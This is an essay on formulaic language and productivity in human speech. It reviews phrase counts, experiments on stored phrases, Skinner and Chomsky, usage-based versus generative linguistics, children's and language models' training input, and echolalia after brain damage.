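Five counts come up again and again in this literature. The results are as Conklin and Schmitt report them.

| Count | Material | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erman and Warren (2000) | Spoken and written English | Combinations of words that native speakers prefer to equivalent ones | 52–58% of the language |
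| Foster (2001) | Native speakers' talk | Stretches that a panel of native speakers judged to be ready-made | 32% |
| Biber and colleagues (1999) | Conversation and academic prose | Strings that recur often, whatever they mean | About 30% of words in conversation, 21% in academic prose |
| Oppenheim (2000) | A short speech, in practice and final versions | Strings identical in both versions | 48–80%, with a mean of 66% |
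| Sorhus (1977) | Spontaneous Canadian English | Items of formulaic language | One for every five words |

Sorhus's figure is a rate of one formula for every five words of speech, not the percentage of words that belong to formulas. That percentage would be 40% if her formulas averaged two words each and 60% if they averaged three.

Oppenheim measured how much people repeat themselves. Her speakers were not native speakers of English, and most of the strings they repeated were idiosyncratic by native standards, as Schmitt points out in *Formulaic Language and Collocation*. They had also just practised their speeches, which gave them an unusually good chance to memorise parts of them. Her figures show that people reuse a lot of their own wording when they talk about the same topic twice, but the figures are a poor guide to how much of the wording in a conversation comes from other people.

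Erman and Warren's method relies on a native speaker's judgement of a text. For each combination of two or more words, the analyst asks whether a synonym could replace one of them without changing the meaning or making the phrase sound odd. If not, they call the combination a prefab. Examples include "hard facts", "in other words" and the future-forming "be going to". They also counted contractions such as "I'm" and "didn't". Wiktorsson left these out when she applied their method, because contractions have no idiomatic meaning. Foster also relied on judgement, but she counted a stretch of speech only if most of her panel had marked it, which is one reason to expect a lower total.

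Biber and colleagues used a computer to count what they called lexical bundles in about five million words of conversation and about five million words of academic prose. A string of three or more words counted as a bundle, whatever its meaning, if it occurred at least ten times per million words and in at least five different texts (Biber 2009, *A corpus-driven approach to formulaic language in English*). The second condition keeps out the pet phrases of a single speaker.

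An invented conversation of 31 words shows how much these methods can differ. Two sisters are clearing out their father's garage, and one asks, "Do you want me to throw away the skis?" The other says, "I don't know what Dad would say. Hang on to them, better safe than sorry." The first replies, "Fair enough. Let's call it a day."

| | Erman and Warren's method (without contractions) | Biber's method |
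|---|---|---|
| Strings marked | throw away; hang on to; better safe than sorry; fair enough; call it a day | do you want me to; I don't know what |
| Words marked | 15 | 9 |
| Share of the conversation | 48% | 29% |

The two methods mark none of the same words. Even well-known idioms are rare, so "better safe than sorry" falls below Biber's threshold. "I don't know what" is common enough, but its words have their usual meanings and aren't fixed in the way that "fair enough" is. The example exaggerates the contrast, since some phrases, such as "on the other hand", pass both tests. A more generous judge might also mark "do you want me to" as the usual English way of offering a favour, which alone would raise the first total to 20 words, or 65%.

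Judges differ on which strings are formulaic. Hugo's *Judging Formulaic Language* (2015) describes pilot studies in which four trained judges marked the formulaic strings in transcripts of speech. Hugo later used 20 of the strings that at least one person had marked. Only one of these, "political change", had been marked by all the judges, and when 20 people rated the strings online from 0 (not formulaic) to 2 (definitely formulaic), it averaged 0.5. People with little or no training in linguistics gave higher ratings on average (0.89) than people with more (0.60). These studies were small, and people agree more when the task is narrower. In *Furiously fast*, two raters checked whether each of 200 strings that a computer had extracted from German texts formed a unit of meaning, and they agreed on 87% of them.

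Conklin and Schmitt conclude from the various counts that formulaic language makes up between a third and a half of discourse. That is a fair summary of the studies, but further counting would not produce a single true figure, because the answer depends on how formulaic language is defined. The stock of phrases is also enormous. Wiktorsson compared essays by American students with essays by Swedish students of English, about 11,000 words from each group. The Americans used 755 different prefabs that name things, qualities and events, and the Swedes used 813, but only 56 appeared in both sets.

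These percentages don't measure how much of what people say is unoriginal. Biber found that only 15% of the bundles in conversation are complete phrases or clauses. Most end where the speaker has to add something new, as in "I don't know what the voltage is here", where the first four words express uncertainty and the rest identifies its subject. Similarly, the two methods together account for 24 of the 31 words in the sisters' conversation, yet it is unlikely that anyone has had that conversation before.

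### Evidence that people store phrases

A phrase could be common just because people often want to say the same thing and put it together from scratch each time. Psychologists test whether people also store such phrases by comparing common phrases with rarer ones made of equally common words.

Inbal Arnon and Neal Snider (2010) tested four-word phrases whose meaning is obvious from the words, such as "don't have to worry" and the less common "don't have to wait". They timed how long people took to decide whether each phrase, shown on a screen, was possible in English. People were faster with the more common phrases, even after Arnon and Snider allowed for the frequency of the individual words and of the shorter strings inside each phrase. People must therefore have learned something about the four-word phrases themselves. The advantage appeared among rare phrases as well as common ones, so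 no threshold frequency separated fast phrases from slow ones.

Ellis and colleagues asked which property of a phrase matters. They used 108 phrases of three to five words from academic English, and mixed them with 108 scrambled strings. Eleven native speakers pressed a key to show whether each string was something they might meet in English. The researchers knew how often each phrase occurred, and also how strongly its words cohere. For a pair of words, the measure of coherence, called mutual information, is

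mutual information = log₂ (actual occurrences ÷ occurrences expected by chance)

In Biber's example, four million words of fiction contain "old" 4,233 times and "dog" 446 times, so the two would appear together by chance about 0.47 times (4,233 × 446 ÷ 4,000,000). "Old dog" occurs 8 times, about 17 times as often as expected, which gives a score of 4.1. "Stray dog" occurs only twice, but "stray" is so rare that the score is 9.1, which makes "stray dog" the more tightly bound phrase.

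The more coherent a phrase was, the faster the native speakers in the experiment recognised it. Once Ellis and colleagues had taken coherence and length into account, frequency had no significant effect. This need not conflict with Arnon and Snider's results, because their more common phrases were probably also more coherent. When two phrases contain equally common words, the words of the phrase that occurs more often also cohere more strongly. For the eleven advanced learners of English who took the same test, frequency mattered and coherence didn't. Perhaps they hadn't yet met the rarer combinations often enough to notice that the words belong together.

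Eye-tracking experiments also support this. Conklin and Schmitt describe one in which native speakers read the last word of "by the skin of his teeth" with fewer and shorter glances than the same word in "the dentist looked at his teeth", because they already knew what was coming.

All these results concern speed, which has more than one explanation. Wray asks whether a faster response shows that a person has stored the phrase whole or only that they assemble it faster, and whether the two really differ. Schmitt calls holistic storage a metaphor and writes that there is no conclusive evidence that people store formulas whole instead of computing them very efficiently. The gradual effect that Arnon and Snider found fits efficient computation at least as well as whole storage. If people either stored a phrase or didn't, we might expect their speed to jump at some level of familiarity, whereas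 people who learn how likely each word is to follow the words before it should get gradually faster as a phrase becomes more familiar. In the terms used earlier, such learning would be statistical generalisation instead of verbatim retrieval.

One experiment avoids part of this difficulty by using a task that people should find harder with common phrases. Anna Sosa and James MacFarlane (2002) asked native speakers to listen for the word "of" in recorded speech. According to Conklin and Schmitt, listeners were slower to notice it in very common combinations such as "kind of", and caught it only 37% of the time, against 60% in rarer ones. Slurred pronunciation can't be the whole explanation, since speakers slurred the rarer combinations just as often. If people hear "kind of" as a single unit, it makes sense that they have trouble finding a word inside it. This is better evidence for whole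 units than a speed advantage is, but it concerns two-word combinations, so it would be rash to extend it to whole clauses.

Schmitt thinks people normally store both a phrase and its parts, so an adult who says "call it a day" as a single unit can still use "call" and "day" separately.

### Children's phrases

Colin Bannard and Danielle Matthews (2008) looked for stored phrases in young children. They picked common strings, such as "sit in your chair", from a large set of recordings of adults talking to a child, and matched them with rare ones, such as "sit in your truck". They then asked 17 two-year-olds and 21 three-year-olds to repeat them. Both groups made fewer mistakes with the common strings. The three-year-olds also said "sit in your" faster when the next word was "chair" than when it was "truck", so they evidently knew something about the whole string before they started to say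 it.

Elena Lieven and colleagues (2003) tried to trace what one two-year-old said back to her earlier speech. They recorded her for five hours a week over six weeks, while her mother kept a diary of her speech, and then examined one hour of talk from the end of that period. It contained 295 utterances of more than one word, and she had said 63% of them in full before. The researchers matched each of the other 109 with the closest thing she had said before. In 74% of these cases, the two differed by a single change, usually a different noun in the same sentence pattern. Only about one in ten of the 295 utterances needed more than one change.

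This is the best evidence that a speaker can get by largely on verbatim retrieval and slot-filling, but it comes from a two-year-old. Short sentences are easy to match to earlier ones, and a child who spends her days with the same mother and toys has reason to repeat herself. The method also shows only that she could have made a sentence by changing an old one, not that she did. Wray and Michael Perkins have proposed that children rely mostly on memorised strings until about 20 months, then build more and more of their speech by grammar, and return to formulas between about eight and eighteen. If so, adults use formulas for a different reason from infants, because adults usually have another way to say something and infants may not.

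### Epic singers and auctioneers

Some adults build long, skilled performances almost entirely from formulas. In the 1920s the classicist Milman Parry noticed that Homer keeps attaching the same descriptions to the same names, as in "swift-footed Achilles", and that the choice of description depends on how much of the line is left to fill. He concluded that the poems came from a tradition of composing aloud. To see how this might work, he travelled to Yugoslavia in the 1930s with his assistant Albert Lord and recorded singers, many of them illiterate, who performed epics thousands of lines long.

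In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Lord described the singers' method. A singer learns phrases that fit the ten-syllable line, patterns for making more of them, and stock scenes such as a hero arming for battle. He uses these to compose the poem while he sings, rather than learning it by heart. The recordings showed that singers changed the wording from one performance to the next, though they often insisted that they repeated a song word for word.

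Parry tested one of them, Avdo Međedović, by having him listen to a song he had never heard and then sing it. The song had 2,294 lines, and his version had 6,313. He kept the story but added descriptions and gave the characters more feeling. He can't have retrieved the extra 4,000 lines as a block, because nobody had ever sung them in that story. He needed both his store of phrases and a good idea of what he wanted to tell.

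Auctioneers and sports announcers also have to stay fluent with very little time to think, and Conklin and Schmitt report Koenraad Kuiper's finding that their speech is largely formulaic. An auctioneer who calls "Five hundred I'm bid, do I hear five fifty?" may have used that frame thousands of times, but he has to put the right numbers in it, and the bidders will object if he doesn't. Epic singers and auctioneers show that a speaker can rely very heavily on formulas and still keep track of what he is saying, but they train for years, so we can't infer from them how formulaic ordinary conversation is.

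### Retrieving a phrase and meaning it

Concluding from these findings that "people are parrots too" requires two doubtful assumptions: that a recurring phrase was retrieved whole from memory, and that a speaker who retrieves a phrase whole isn't attending to its meaning.

The frequency of a phrase doesn't establish that people retrieve it whole from memory. Biber measured how fixed four-word bundles are by checking how often each word appears when the other three are present. In academic prose, "other" fills the one-word gap in "on the ... hand" three times in four, while "nature" fills the gap in "the ... of the" only 1% of the time. "The nature of the" is common, but it looks much more like an ordinary noun in an ordinary frame than like a phrase that writers keep ready-made.

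The second assumption is wrong because a speaker who recalls a phrase whole can still have a reason for using it. An air traffic controller may well retrieve the fixed phrase "cleared for takeoff" in one piece, but she withholds it while another aircraft is on the runway. A shopper who tells an assistant "I'm just looking, thanks" wouldn't say so if she wanted help. Sinclair's description of formulas as single choices allows for this, since choosing a phrase whole is still choosing it. Wray goes further and argues that people use formulas because of their effect on listeners. Talking like the people around you makes them more willing to help, and a familiar phrase is harder to misunderstand. On her account, speakers often use formulas because they want something from somebody, which is what Bender means by communicative intent.

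People sometimes produce a formula without thinking. When a waiter says "Enjoy your meal," a customer may answer "You too" and regret it a second later. The cue set off the reply, and the meaning played little part. But the counts include both this reply and the air traffic controller's "cleared for takeoff," so even an exact figure for the share of formulas in speech wouldn't measure how often people talk without attending to what they mean.

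Listeners nevertheless judge a speaker's sincerity partly by whether they use stock phrases. Wray cites a 2009 study by M. Catherine Gruber of defendants at sentencing, who could seem insincere when they expressed regret in formulaic phrases. The study concerns the impression they made. A defendant who is sorry may use the same words as one who isn't, so the judge needs other evidence to tell them apart.

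## How people go beyond the phrases they have heard

Stock phrases may make up a third to a half of what people say, but people also produce and understand sentences they have never encountered. Linguists call this ability productivity, and anyone who describes speech as pattern recall has to explain it. The modern argument about how to explain it began with a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner and a hostile review of that book by a young linguist, Noam Chomsky.

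### Speech as learned response

Skinner had made his name by training rats and pigeons. A hungry rat that gets a food pellet whenever it presses a bar will press more often, and if pellets come only while a light is flashing, it will learn to wait for the light. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), he proposed that people learn to talk in much the same way. In his account, a diner says "Pass the salt" because she has no salt, a listener is present, and listeners have responded to such words before by handing it over. The habit can also carry over to objects that cannot respond, as when a pool player says "Stop!" to a ball about to drop into a pocket because so many people have stopped when she said it to them.

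This is close to a worked-out version of "so r u". Skinner even held that a speaker's intention "may be reduced to contingencies of reinforcement", meaning the past consequences of similar remarks. If he was right, the communicative intent that Bender finds in people but not in machines isn't something people have beyond their learned habits.

Skinner suggested that speakers acquire larger and larger units, so that a lumber-camp cook who calls "Come and get it!" is doing nothing more complicated than ringing a dinner bell. But he also described frames, which let people do more than repeat themselves. Someone who has learned "the boy's gun", "the boy's shoe" and "the boy's hat" has the frame "the boy's ...", and can fill the slot with "bicycle" the first time the boy gets one.

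### Chomsky's review

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) argued that Skinner's terms had a clear meaning in the laboratory but not outside it. Skinner had written that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky pointed out that the same person might have said "Tilted", "Hanging too low" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner would have to trace each remark to a different property, and he could identify that property only after the person had spoken, so his theory couldn't predict what anyone would say.

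Chomsky made the same complaint about the rest of Skinner's vocabulary. Being deprived of salt is fairly clear, but it is hard to say what someone is deprived of when they say "Let me fix it", unless "deprived of" just means "wants". Skinner also counted a writer as reinforced by readers centuries later. Chomsky remarked that if people respond properly to threats only because of what followed such threats in the past, nobody could respond properly to "Your money or your life" unless they had been killed before.

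Chomsky's review is not entirely fair. He spent several pages on the theory that all learning depends on satisfying a drive such as hunger, though he acknowledged that Skinner rejected that definition of reinforcement. Skinner never wrote a reply. In a lecture in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, he conceded that he had no doubt shirked a responsibility by not replying, and he welcomed an answer by the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale. MacCorquodale argued in 1970 that about half of what Chomsky attacked was other people's behaviourism.

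Chomsky's objections to frames have lasted better. "Friendly young dogs seem harmless" and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" share a frame, since both have "-ly", "-s" and "-less" on the first, third and fifth words, but only the first is a sentence. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" also look alike, but without "can be", we say that struggling artists *are* a nuisance and that marking papers *is* one. English speakers get this right because they know that the first phrase is about artists and the second is about marking, which the word order and endings don't show. Chomsky concluded that each speaker has internalised a grammar, and that the speed with which children do this suggests that humans are "somehow specially designed" for it.

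These examples are strong evidence against frames made of particular words and endings. They are weaker evidence against frames whose gaps take a kind of word, such as a noun that names what the sentence is about. But such frames are already close to rules, and Skinner did not explain how a speaker would acquire them.

### The creative aspect of language use

Chomsky later called three features of ordinary speech the "creative aspect of language use", and in *Cartesian Linguistics* (2009), first published in 1966, he traced the idea to Descartes' remarks on talking machines. Speech is unbounded, because there is no limit to how many different things a person can say. It is free of control by the situation, as the remarks about the painting show. But it is also appropriate to the situation, so other people can see the point of it. Chomsky argues in *Persistent Topics in Linguistic Theory*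 that a speaker with this ability must have internalised rules that give meanings to an unbounded set of sentences.

A frame lets speakers build phrases of unlimited length if one of its gaps accepts phrases built from the same frame. A store of whole phrases can't do this, however large it is. The frame "the boy's [something]" isn't enough either, because the owner never changes. But a speaker with the frame "[someone]'s [something]" can say "the boy's sister", put that in the first gap to get "the boy's sister's dentist", and repeat the step indefinitely. Linguists call this recursion. To explain why speech is unbounded, we therefore need to know how abstract people's gaps are and where people get them.

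Stored phrases do reasonably well on appropriateness when the situation is familiar, because learning "Good morning" includes learning when to say it. They are much less help to someone who has to tell a plumber that the tortoise has eaten the washer. She can use ordinary frames, but no past occasion will tell her that this is the thing to say. Nor does a stock of phrases explain why she says it instead of making a joke or complaining about the bill. (Freedom from the situation is not impressive by itself. Somebody who drew phrases out of a hat would have it too.)

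A grammar doesn't explain these choices either. It determines which sentences are possible and what they can mean, and Chomsky wrote in the review that this is not an account of what speakers actually do. So although unboundedness is a problem only for those who think people speak from a phrasebook, everyone has to explain how speakers find the fitting remark.

### Wugs

At almost the same time, in 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko tested whether children could go beyond what they had heard. She showed children aged four to seven a picture of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two of the creatures and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ..." About nine in ten said "wugs". They can't have retrieved the plural from memory, because Berko had made up the word "wug".

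The children did much worse with some other words. Only 36% gave "tasses" as the plural of "tass", and most of the rest said "two tass", although 91% could say "glasses". A child with a general method for words that end in an "s" sound should manage both. It looks as if many of the children had learned "glasses" as a whole word, so they were relying on memory for this ending even though they could generalise with another.

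Berko concluded that children have rules. Her results rule out verbatim retrieval as the only process, but processes other than rules would also produce "wugs". "Wug" rhymes with "bug" and "rug", so a child could adapt "bugs" by analogy, or could have learned that words with similar endings tend to take similar plurals. The adults in the study seemed to use analogy. When Berko told them about a man who knows how to "gling" and asked what he did yesterday, most said "glang" or "glung", which rhyme with "rang" and "flung", instead of the "glinged" that a strict rule would produce. Hardly any of the children said "glang" or "glung".

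### Systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out another way in which understanding one sentence is tied to understanding others. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity, and observed that we wouldn't expect it of someone who had learned a language by memorising an enormous phrasebook.

Their explanation was that people build sentences, and thoughts, out of parts that keep their meaning when rearranged. If you know what "John", "loves" and "the girl" mean, and that in English the lover comes first, you can understand both sentences. They were arguing against the neural networks of the 1980s, the ancestors of today's language models. They accepted that someone could build a network that handled both sentences, but argued that it would be just as easy to build one that handled only one, so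 the networks didn't explain why we never meet people who understand only one.

This is a strong argument against the view that people recall whole phrases, but a weaker one against the view that they use learned patterns. A speaker who has learned the pattern "[someone] loves [someone]" can form both sentences, provided that both gaps accept the same people. A child has good reason to assume they do, after often hearing the same names before and after verbs.

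Adults are also not perfectly systematic when the material is entirely new. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught 25 people a tiny invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating the previous circle three times. People interpreted new combinations correctly about 80% of the time. Some of their mistakes came from sensible habits that were wrong here, such as assuming that each word stands for one circle.

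### Two explanations of productivity

Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky, explain productivity by an abstract grammar that isn't a summary of the sentences a person has heard. In 1957 Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers recognise this as grammatical but meaningless, and hear the same words in reverse order as a jumble, even though presumably nobody had ever said either. Generative linguists also argue that children hear too little, and the wrong sort of thing, to work out such a grammar unaided. The sentences a child hears are always compatible with many different rules, yet children end up with much the same ones. Most generative linguists therefore think people are born with a universal grammar, which limits the rules a child will consider.

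Some of their best evidence comes from things children say that the adults around them don't. Some English-speaking children go through a stage of asking questions like "Who do you think who is in the box?" Speakers of some German dialects also ask questions this way, which is what one might expect if the children were trying out an option that human languages allow.

Usage-based linguists such as Michael Tomasello, Joan Bybee and Adele Goldberg think that people build their grammar out of examples, using general abilities such as noticing similarities and sorting things into categories. A child begins with whole expressions like "Where's Daddy?" and "Where's the ball?" She notices what they share and gets "Where's ...?" Later she notices what that frame has in common with "What's ...?" and "Who's ...?", and so on, until she has patterns with no particular words in them. These linguists can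 explain the question about the box as two familiar chunks, "who do you think" and "who is in the box", joined together.

Tomasello kept a diary of his daughter's speech in her second year. For some time she used "cut" only in the frame "cut ...", but "draw" in several frames, so she didn't yet seem to have a general idea of how verbs work. In experiments, he and his colleagues taught children new verbs in one kind of sentence and found that children under three seldom used them in another. Generative linguists reply that a child may know more than she says. In 2006 Yael Gertner, Cynthia Fisher and Julie Eisengart played 21-month-olds a sentence like "The duck is gorping the bunny" while showing them two films. The children tended to look at the film in which the duck was doing something to the bunny, even though "gorping" meant nothing to them. Children evidently have some abstract grasp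 of word order before they are two, which is earlier than the diary suggests, but they could have learned it by then.

Bybee argues that whether a pattern produces new words depends more on how many different words a speaker has met in it than on how often they have met it. People say "went" constantly, but it is one word, and nobody models new past tenses on it. They hear "-ed" on thousands of different verbs and can put it on any new one. The pattern in "ring, rang" and "sing, sang" falls in between, with just enough verbs that an adult may say "glang" as the past tense of the made-up verb "gling".

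New forms of this kind can enter a language permanently. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, gives the example of the Latin word for eighteen, *duodeviginti*, or "two from twenty". Most Latin numbers between ten and twenty were built by adding, and as Latin turned into Italian, speakers followed that pattern to coin a new word for eighteen, *diciotto*, or "ten and eight".

Goldberg applies the same idea to whole sentences. In her example "He sneezed the napkin off the table", "sneeze" normally takes no object, but we understand at once that the sneeze moved the napkin. She explains that people have learned a pattern from sentences with verbs like "put", "push" and "throw", in which somebody moves an object somewhere by doing something to it. The pattern has its own meaning, which supplies part of the meaning of the new sentence. Her account also has to explain why people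 don't stretch patterns further and say "Explain me this" on the model of "Tell me this". Goldberg's answer is that we keep hearing "Explain this to me" where someone might have said "Explain me this", and eventually conclude that the second version isn't an option.

In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text. The model grouped words that behave alike, instead of only counting pairs of words, and it made Chomsky's sentence about colourless green ideas roughly 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Chomsky was right about models that only count strings, but a model that generalises over kinds of word can give a higher probability to a new grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one.

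Usage-based and generative linguists agree that adults have abstract knowledge and can say new things. They disagree about where that knowledge comes from and whether it is separate from remembered examples. If usage-based linguists are right, it is fair to say that people talk by recombining patterns, but this is not a criticism, because the patterns include meanings and let people say new things. If generative linguists are right, patterns picked up from other speakers explain the less interesting parts of human speech, and the reply that people are also parrots mostly fails.

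### Bread and butter, bishops and seamstresses

Emily Morgan and Roger Levy (2016) found a way to observe both memory and general knowledge in the same people. English speakers say "bread and butter" and hardly ever "butter and bread". They might simply remember the phrase, but they also have general preferences about the order of such pairs, such as putting the shorter word first, or the more powerful person, or men before women. These preferences apply even to pairs that hardly anyone has come across, such as "bishops and seamstresses".

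"Bread and butter" can't settle the matter alone, because "bread" is the shorter word and so both explanations predict the same order. Morgan and Levy therefore used many pairs, some common and some entirely new. They estimated people's experience of each common pair from how often each order occurs in a large collection of text, and built a statistical model of the general preferences. They asked people to choose between the two orders, and in a separate experiment timed people as they read sentences word by word. The general preferences helped predict which order people found easier with new pairs, while reading times for very common pairs depended mainly on which order people had met more often.

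A simple formula shows how such a trade-off could work. Suppose that the general preferences give an order the probability *p*, and that they carry as much weight as *k* past encounters. If someone has met the pair *n* times, *m* of them in that order, the probability becomes

(k × p + m) ÷ (k + n)

With *k* set at 10 and the other figures also invented, we get:

| Pair | General preference for this order | Heard in this order | Resulting probability |
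|---|---|---|---|
| bishops and seamstresses | 0.80 | never heard in either order | 0.80 |
| bishops and seamstresses, after one "seamstresses and bishops" | 0.80 | 0 times out of 1 | 0.73 |
| bride and groom | 0.40 | 490 times out of 500 | 0.97 |

People's general habit of putting men first would favour "groom and bride", but hearing "bride and groom" five hundred times outweighs that habit. Hearing a phrase only once with "seamstresses" before the men has very little effect on it.

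Morgan and Levy take their results to support theories in which people both reuse whole phrases and compose them. That seems right, though the results don't show that people have two separate mechanisms. The formula describes a single process that relies on general tendencies until there is enough evidence about the particular case. Nor do the results decide between the two schools of linguistics, since people may well have learned to put the powerful first by hearing "king and country" and "lord and lady". But they do show that a speaker can mostly recall "bread and butter" and mostly compose the next pair of nouns, so it's a mistake to ask whether people recall or compose as if they had to do only one.

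### How much children and models learn from

In the 1980s the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley recorded American families at home, and later estimated from the recordings that young children hear about 3 to 11 million words a year. At that rate, a ten-year-old has heard about 30 to 110 million words. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is as many as the child who hears the most would hear in a million years.

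Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, conclude from differences like this that the models are "useless for linguistics". In their view children build sentence structures in their minds with very little input, and pass through stages that look nothing like the training of a model. They add a comparison of energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while one data centre in Memphis reportedly needed 70 megawatts to run 100,000 chips. (This tells us more about the hardware than about how either learner arrives at a grammar.)

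They were replying to Futrell and Mahowald (2026), who accept in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that models need vastly more text than children, and that this difference is important, but dispute that an inborn grammar must explain it. Neural networks with grammatical structure built in learn from somewhat less text, but still need far more than a child does. The difference could as easily come from children having a better general method of learning, or from their being able to see and handle the things people are talking about. Models can also be trained on much less text, and Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews evidence that they can pick up the hierarchical structure of sentences from about as many words as a child hears.

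Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment that bears on Chomsky's argument that the examples are compatible with too many rules. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on simple English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb, so the text fitted equally well with the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun. They then tested the models on sentences like "The key to the cabinets is on the table", where the two rules require different verbs. The models preferred "is", as people do, although nobody had built the subject rule into them. This shows that a learner without an inborn grammar can choose the same rule as a person, but not that children do it the same way.

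Bolhuis and colleagues also argue from "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on counting words instead of on sentence structure. They say that people's brains treat such languages differently from real ones, but that models learn both equally well. Futrell and Mahowald had worked on a study in which every impossible variant of English was harder for models to learn than English. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the hardest variant was just shuffled words, which is no language at all, and that the differences for the rest were small. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reply that people can learn impossible rules too. Both sides cite the same 2003 experiment, in which volunteers learned real rules of Italian and made-up impossible ones. A brain region involved in language responded differently to the impossible rules, but the volunteers learned them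 about as quickly and as well as the real ones, so people would fail a test based on what a learner can learn, as the models do.

Bolhuis and colleagues also object that models are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas human language consists of structures in the mind. Futrell and Mahowald reply that children learn from streams of sound, and nobody concludes that they know only sound patterns. They think the models' success is good news for usage-based linguistics, because the models came out of that tradition and show that learning from examples can go much further than most people expected. But they don't think it refutes generative linguistics. If the models turned out to have learned on their own the structures that generative linguists describe, that would be a striking victory for the generative side.

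This seems the more reasonable position. The gap in input is strong evidence that children and models learn differently. It doesn't show that they end up with something different, just as needing a thousand lessons doesn't show that a person can't drive. But the gap does make models harder to test. When a four-year-old says something surprising, her parents can often be fairly sure that she has never heard it before. When a model trained on 11 trillion words produces a sentence that looks new to us, the training text may contain a near-copy.

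## Speech and understanding in the brain

Healthy adults recall phrases, compose new ones and understand what they hear at the same time, so we can't tell from their speech whether any of these abilities depends on the others. Brain damage can impair some of them and spare others. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, have repeated and recited speech without any sign of understanding it, while others could barely put a sentence together but still did arithmetic.

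### The 1968 case

In 1968 the neurologists Norman Geschwind, Fred Quadfasel and José Segarra described a young woman who had survived carbon monoxide poisoning with severe brain damage. Over about nine years of observation, she never asked for anything, answered a question or showed that she understood what people said to her. She produced no sentences of her own, and unprompted she said only a few stock phrases such as "Hi, Daddy".

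But other people's words could prompt her to speak. Whitaker reports in *Brain Damage and Phonological Organization* that she repeated things people said to her, and completed songs and proverbs when she heard the first line. If a doctor said "Ask me no questions", she might reply, "I'll tell you no lies." The question "Is this a rose?" could trigger "Roses are red, violets are blue", much as the word "father" triggered one of ELIZA's stock replies. She pronounced all this normally.

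She even learned new material, including radio songs written after her illness. Her doctors tested this by stopping a record partway, and she would carry on alone for a few lines with the right words and tune. She could also sing both the usual words to "Let Me Call You Sweetheart" and a parody. She could therefore still store new strings of words and retrieve them on cue, almost purely by verbatim recall.

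After her death, the doctors found that most of her cortex, the brain's outer layer, had degenerated on both sides. The main exceptions were two regions that matter for speech, Broca's area near the front and Wernicke's area further back, and the fibres connecting them. Geschwind and his colleagues concluded that these areas still worked but were cut off from the rest of the brain, and so from whatever she had once known about roses or her father. They called this isolation of the speech area.

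It is less certain that she understood nothing at all. Geschwind (1974) himself concluded that comprehension is not a single ability. She had to recognise "Ask me no questions" to complete it, and she managed some other tasks that required telling things apart but failed others. He compared her to patients who can't follow a command to move one arm but do stand up when told to. The damage also reached structures deep in the brain, some of which help to control movement, so she might have understood a request but been unable to act on it. At a conference, a linguist asked Whitaker how anyone had got her to repeat sentences if she didn't respond to speech. The answer was that her responses were spontaneous, so her doctors had to rely heavily on watching for them. Still, if she had followed much of what she heard, it would be hard to explain why she went nine years without making a request or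 giving an answer, especially as her mouth and voice worked well.

Later patients with smaller injuries make the separation more convincing. *Prominent Echolalia From Isolation of the Speech Area* describes a 58-year-old man who suddenly stopped talking after a stroke. He was alert and attentive, but he couldn't follow simple commands or name objects. He tried to answer questions in short, barely intelligible phrases, so he evidently still wanted to communicate. A month after surgery on an artery in his neck, he said almost nothing of his own but repeated whole sentences fluently and sometimes parroted the examiner's remarks.

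Such patients are very rare. López-Barroso, Paredes-Pacheco and colleagues (2023), in *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression of mixed transcortical aphasia*, cite a survey of 1,200 stroke patients in Lausanne that found only four, and three other surveys, covering more than 700 people with aphasia, that found none. They also doubt that isolation is the whole explanation. The same symptoms have followed a single stroke at the front of the brain, and even damage to large parts of the speech areas, which should be intact if isolation is the cause. In some patients the right hemisphere may do the repeating. Berthier, Torres-Prioris and López-Barroso (2017), in *Thinking on Treating Echolalia in Aphasia*, mention a patient with left-sided damage who stopped echoing when doctors injected a sedative into the artery that supplies the right side of the brain. This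 dispute over which part of the brain produces the echo doesn't cast doubt on the observation that people can repeat sentences they don't understand.

Some echoes involve more than verbatim repetition. Berthier and colleagues describe bilingual patients who echo in their other language, repeating "What time is it?" as "Quelle heure est-il?" In 1976 Harry Whitaker reported on a woman with dementia who rarely spoke except to echo others. She tended to correct grammatical mistakes in the sentences she echoed, but she repeated nonsensical sentences unchanged. It seems a person can keep applying rules of grammar after losing most of their understanding of what sentences mean. If so, evidence that a speaker uses abstract rules and not just stored strings doesn't show that the speaker understands.

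### Automatic speech

People who have lost nearly all their speech often keep a few expressions. In the 1870s, the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson held that to speak is to make propositions, or put words together to tell somebody something, and that his patients had lost this ability. They kept what he called automatic speech, such as oaths, greetings and odd phrases they repeated on every occasion. One patient, a clerk who had fallen ill after long work on a catalogue, could say only "List complete". A patient might swear when annoyed but be unable to say the same word when Jackson asked for it.

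Jackson held that the same word can be automatic or propositional, depending on how it is used. A patient who says "no" to every question is speaking automatically and conveys nothing, while one who says "no" only when he disagrees is making a proposition, even with a single word. Counting formulaic sequences would not distinguish these two uses.

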